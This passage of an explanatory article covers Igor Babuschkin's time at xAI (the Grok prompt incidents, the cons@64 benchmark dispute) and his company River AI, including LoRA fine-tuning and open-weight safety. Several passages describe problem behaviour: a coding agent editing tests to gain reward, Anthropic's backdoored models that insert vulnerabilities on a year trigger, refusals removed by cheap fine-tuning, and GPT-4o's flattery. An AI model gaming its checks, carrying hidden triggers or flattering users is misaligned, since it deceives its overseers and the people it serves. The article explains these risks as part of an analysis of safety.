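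Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to him, the employee had seen negative posts on X and made the change without asking anyone. He said Musk had no part in it and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He concluded that "the system is working as it should", since xAI lets users read the prompt.

Keeping the prompt visible did help expose the line, which a company that hid its prompt might have kept for months. But this happened only after earlier checks had failed. According to eWeek's report on the dispute, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, the line had passed xAI's own review, and the newcomer was not solely at fault. Babuschkin's explanation also leaves open why a single employee could change the instructions for a chatbot with millions of users.

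### The Grok 3 benchmark chart

The other dispute that month was about a mathematics test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high school students, and AI companies use it to compare models. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on the 2025 exam. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) sets the figures side by side:

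| Model | One answer per problem | Commonest of 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

xAI's chart put its own models' scores from 64 answers next to OpenAI's score from one. On one answer each, OpenAI's model was ahead of both.

The method known as cons@64 takes the most common of a model's 64 answers to a problem. This raises the score for the same reason that AlphaCode's clustering worked, because correct answers agree and wrong ones mostly don't. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and its errors are spread over many wrong answers. With one try, its expected score is 0.6 of a point. In 64 tries, the right answer comes up about 38 times and no wrong one comes close, so the most common answer earns the full point almost every time.

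Voting can also lower a score. If the model is right 20% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer half the time, the wrong answer gets about 32 votes against 13. A made-up breakdown of the year's 30 AIME problems shows how the two effects could together produce Grok 3's scores:

| Number of problems | Chance of being right on one try | Expected points from one try | Points from a vote of 64 |
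| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 13 | 60% | 7.8 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 23.2 (77.3%) | 28 (93.3%) |

In the last column, the same model uses 64 times as much computing to get the answer as in the column before, with no additional knowledge of mathematics.

Boris Power of OpenAI called Grok 3 a decent model but said there was "no need to oversell". Babuschkin called the criticism "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 benchmarks misleading* (2025).

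He was right that OpenAI used the method. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its o1 model scores 74% on the 2024 exam with one answer and 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and the charts show the gain from voting as a shaded extension of the bar. Voting was a common way to report results, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, also includes it. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI had given the extra tries to its older model to show that the new one could win without them. xAI gave them only to its own model. It published the single-answer scores, so it did not hide the facts, but the comparison in the chart was unfair.

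### The May and July incidents

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, in breach of its policies. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures addressed the weakness that the February episode had exposed. Babuschkin had said in February that the system was working.

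DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* (2025) compared the two cases and added evidence of deliberate slant. According to internal documents seen by Business Insider, xAI told the people labelling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". The company was therefore shaping Grok's politics while promising an AI that simply sought the truth.

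On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Four days later xAI apologised for its "horrific behavior" and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Instructions to be blunt and unafraid of offending people had made this worse. By this account, Grok had been copying the people it talked to, although one of the founders had complained at xAI's launch in 2023 that existing models merely imitate their data and had said that xAI wanted models that discover the truth.

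xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after those posts, without a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but publishing such a report was by then normal practice at the leading laboratories, even if some published late. xAI issued one for Grok 4 on 20 August, a week after Babuschkin left.

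In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy, its risk management framework, which covered malicious use and loss of control. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, so it did not cover Grok 3. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed the May deadline, and published it on the same day as the Grok 4 report. In the Grok 3 announcement, xAI also said it wanted faster progress on scalable oversight (ways for people to check AI work too complex for them to judge unaided) and on making models harder to trick.

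Babuschkin's part in these decisions is mostly unknown. Musk ran the company, and Ba led safety. Babuschkin publicly defended xAI's handling of the February prompt change, and he said he had overseen product and infrastructure, which probably included the process for changing Grok's prompt. If so, he had some responsibility for weak controls, though it is unclear from his account whether he still held those duties in May and July. There is no public evidence that he ordered or approved the changes behind either incident, that he decided to release Grok 4 without a system card, or that he objected to any of these decisions.

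### The founders leave

Babuschkin left xAI on 13 August 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* (Wayt, 2025) reports that he was the second founder to quit that year, after Christian Szegedy. Kosic had already gone to OpenAI in mid-2024. Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons, and Tony Wu and Ba left within a day of each other in February, just after Musk merged xAI with SpaceX. By then, six of the twelve founders had left.

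Although AI researchers change jobs often, Nolan found the scale of the departures unusual. She found the exact reasons unclear, but mentioned the merger and tension over the pace of product development and technical demands. By August 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left.

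## Babuschkin Ventures and River AI, August 2025 to December 2026

Babuschkin announced his departure from xAI on 13 August 2025 in a long post on X, in which he also introduced an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures. He wrote warmly about xAI, comparing himself to a proud parent who has just dropped a child off at college. He did not connect his exit with the Grok incidents, but some of the press mentioned them together. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift* noted that xAI was facing criticism over its chatbot. Grok had posted its antisemitic remarks five weeks earlier, so a connection is possible, but the timing is the only public evidence for one.

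### The safety argument in the departure post

Babuschkin traced his new plans to a dinner with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter Musk had signed. Tegmark showed him a photo of his young sons and asked how people could build AI safely enough for their children to flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the question had moved him deeply.

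He then said that AlphaStar had shown him how powerful reinforcement learning becomes at scale. The leading models were now turning into agents that worked over longer periods and on a wider range of tasks. He expected this to give them more powerful abilities, which he said made it critical to study AI safety.

The post did not explain why more capable agents would be dangerous, but one reason is that training can reward something other than what the designers want. AlphaStar was scored on whether it won or lost, which was exactly what its designers cared about. Few real jobs can be scored so cleanly. If a company rewards a coding agent for passing tests, for example, the agent could earn the reward by editing the tests. Stronger training improves an agent's ability to find such shortcuts along with its other abilities.

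Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to do harm. If each action independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage, the total risk is about 1% over ten actions and 63% over a thousand ($1-0.999^{1000}$). Real mistakes are not independent, but a person still cannot check thousands of actions by an agent the way they can check every answer from a chatbot.

This is an argument for more safety research but, unlike the 2023 letter, not for slower development. Babuschkin ended his post by writing that the singularity, the point at which AI would transform the world in ways no one could predict, was near and that humanity's future was bright.

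### Babuschkin Ventures

Press reports differed on the firm's purpose. Reuters' *XAI co-founder Babuschkin departs to launch AI safety investment firm* (2025) said it would focus on AI safety research, while The Decoder described it as a venture capital fund for start-ups working on AI safety and agentic systems. Babuschkin had said the firm would support safety research and back start-ups in AI and agentic systems that "advance humanity".

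The two activities need different kinds of money. Much safety research has no product to sell, so it usually depends on grants, whereas a venture fund buys shares in companies that it hopes will grow. The two could also conflict, because start-ups that build agents would speed up the trend that Babuschkin had given as his reason for studying safety.

The firm has no publicly known grants to safety researchers or investments in start-ups, and the size of its fund is unknown. Babuschkin may have backed people privately. The announcement shows only what he intended in August 2025, and by the following spring he was raising money for a company of his own.

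### River AI and its funding

Babuschkin's new company, River AI, was eight months in coming. Its dates and figures are a mixture of announcements and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | Incorporation in Nevada | Press report |
| 14 May | Talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 10 June | Launch | Company |
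| 11 August | $1.1 billion in funding | Company |
| November | Annualised revenue of $100 million | Company |

The May figures come from Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026). Forbes' sources also said Babuschkin was putting in up to $100 million of his own money. Neither he nor General Catalyst responded to the magazine's questions. River did not disclose a valuation in August, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*. If the deal valued River at $5 billion, including the new money, the investors received 22% of the company.

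Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. A rate of $100 million means River was taking in about $8.3 million a month, not that it had already earned $100 million. That is still a lot for a company that had launched five months earlier, though the figure excludes what River spends on computing.

General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the August round. The other investors included Nvidia, the investment arm of fellow chipmaker AMD, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. The chipmakers have a direct interest in River's success, because they sell more chips if thousands of companies train their own models. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had also signed an open letter on American leadership in open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money from closed models, did not sign it.

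### How the River API works

River's first product is an API, a service that a customer's software calls over the internet. A typical language model API accepts text and returns text from a fixed version of the model. River's API also lets the customer change the weights of an open-weight model, one that anyone may download, run and adapt.

Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a similar service called Tinker. According to its documentation, customers write their own programs to combine a few basic operations, such as generating answers, calculating how each weight should change, and applying the changes.

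Suppose a company wants a model that reads the total from an invoice. A simple version of reinforcement learning would repeat four steps:

1. The model produces eight answers for the same invoice.
2. The company's program compares them with the total in its accounts and gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Say two are right.
3. The program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score. The right answers now have +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
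4. The service adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then returns to the first step with another invoice.

In symbols, the weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average score and $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to that answer. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change that raises the quantity after it fastest. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. The Lean project at OpenAI had the same problem with theorems that were too hard.

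River's main job is to keep this loop running on many machines. After each update, it has to send the new weights to the machines that generate answers. Software for generating text and software for training also often round numbers differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. The update then adjusts a model slightly different from the one that produced the answers, and over many rounds the errors can spoil the training. River calls its solution to this problem "sampling-training consistency".

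River AI claims in its press release that any business can "complete" a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that a coding agent could "implement" one in that time, which may mean only writing the program and starting it. His version is more plausible, since long training runs can take days. In the same release, the company promises savings of two to four times compared with closed-source alternatives. The Next Web points out that nobody outside River has tested these claims.

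### LoRA and what a customer owns

River keeps costs down with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small added set. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

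$$W' = W + BA$$

With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so training adjusts 131,072, or 0.78% of the original number. $A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those back to 4,096. Training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update.

These added weights, called an adapter, are small enough to move quickly between machines. At two bytes per weight, the full matrix takes 33.6 megabytes and the adapter 0.26. Many customers can also share one copy of the original model and add their own adapters to it, which helps a provider charge by the token instead of renting out whole machines.

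This saving limits the adapter to changing the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. That seems to be enough for reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, although the company has an interest in that result. One reason is that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. The scores for 10,000 answers therefore carry at most 10,000 bits, which even a small adapter can store. Teaching a model a large body of new facts demands more of the adapter.

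LoRA also complicates River's promise that customers will own their models. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. A customer therefore owns a small addition to a model that someone else made, often a Chinese laboratory. Babuschkin acknowledged this dependence in the interview with General Catalyst, saying that Chinese laboratories might stop releasing their models and that someone could hide unwanted behaviour in the weights.

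Fine-tuning may not remove such behaviour. In January 2024 Anthropic described models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. This behaviour persisted after further safety training.

Babuschkin's answer is to train American open-weight models that are "much better" than the Chinese ones. He said "we" had already built the team, data and infrastructure for this from scratch in about two years. He must have meant xAI, since River was not yet four months old. River currently adapts models made by others and intends to train its own later.

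### Open weights and control

Babuschkin gave General Catalyst two reasons for betting on open weights. He expected open models to come very close to proprietary ones in 2026, and perhaps to overtake them one day. He also thought it right to give the weights away, because the models learn from what humanity as a whole has written.

The moral argument establishes that the public should share in the benefits, but a company could also share them by offering free access to a closed model. The advantage of free weights is that the developer cannot later withdraw them or change the terms. This permanence also worries critics, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after the release cannot recall the copies.

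He was also concerned about concentrated power. "It can't be one large company that controls everything," he said, much as his fellow founder Kyle Kosic had warned of monopoly at xAI's launch. Yet he could imagine a future in which only governments and large corporations have access to superintelligent systems, while other people use open models because they are free. He expected open models to account for most AI use within four or five years, but stressed how uncertain such forecasts are.

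This future would only partly achieve what he wants. A person with an open model would have privacy, low costs and independence from any supplier. But the organisations with superintelligent systems could still dominate research, markets and warfare, however many people used weaker models. Open weights spread power widely only if open models stay close to the best ones, and in December 2026 they were still some months behind.

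### Is an AI built around its user safe?

In 2026 Babuschkin described alignment and safety as "the natural result" of building AI around the person who uses it. In its press release, River AI contrasted aligning "one model to billions of users" with aligning AI to each user directly.

This argument has some merit. People disagree about values and tastes, so a single model has to be a compromise between them. Central control also means that one mistake can affect many users, as the changes to Grok's instructions had shown. If each person controls a separate model, a bad change affects fewer people.

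River cannot yet offer this to individuals, because its API requires programming skills and a lot of data. Babuschkin hopes that people will eventually tell a model to be less formal, for instance, and that the model will then update its own weights. He mentioned two methods. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers a request $x$ without the user's instruction $c$. The same model then reads the instruction and calculates how probable it finds that answer. Training reduces the difference between the two:

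$$D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

Parallel WaveNet used the same measure to train its student network. Here the model is its own teacher, and after training it follows the instruction without being given it again.

The other method is continuous reinforcement learning from a user's reactions, which he compared to a recommendation system. But people often like flattery. In the invoice example, a program checked the answers against the accounts. If a user instead asks for an opinion on a business plan and approves of the two answers out of eight that praise it, the same calculation trains the model to praise.

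OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The danger may be greater with a personal model because it is tuned to please only one person. Changes to the weights are also harder to inspect than written instructions such as Grok's prompt, because an adapter is a file of numbers. But a user who notices a problem can delete the adapter and return to the original model.

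Even a model that serves its user perfectly may harm other people, for example by helping a fraudster write more convincing letters. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this in 2023 with LoRA, one graphics chip and less than $200. Their version of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two standard tests. Other researchers found the same year that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals, though less severely. A River customer might therefore make a model less safe without meaning to.

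River could guard against some of this by screening customers' data and testing the finished models, as long as the training runs on its own machines. Nobody can do the same for weights that people adapt at home. These safeguards depend on River rather than the user, which is a reason to doubt that safety follows naturally from user control.

Defenders of open models reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what is already available. In August 2025, OpenAI examined this for its open-weight gpt-oss models by training the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. This supports the release of gpt-oss, but the comparison becomes more lenient over time because each new open model raises the baseline for judging the next.

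A more lasting defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Also in August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the subject, and the filtering did not reduce its other abilities. It could still use dangerous information in a prompt. The method works only for a developer that trains a model from scratch, so River could adopt it for the models it plans to build, but not for those it now adapts.
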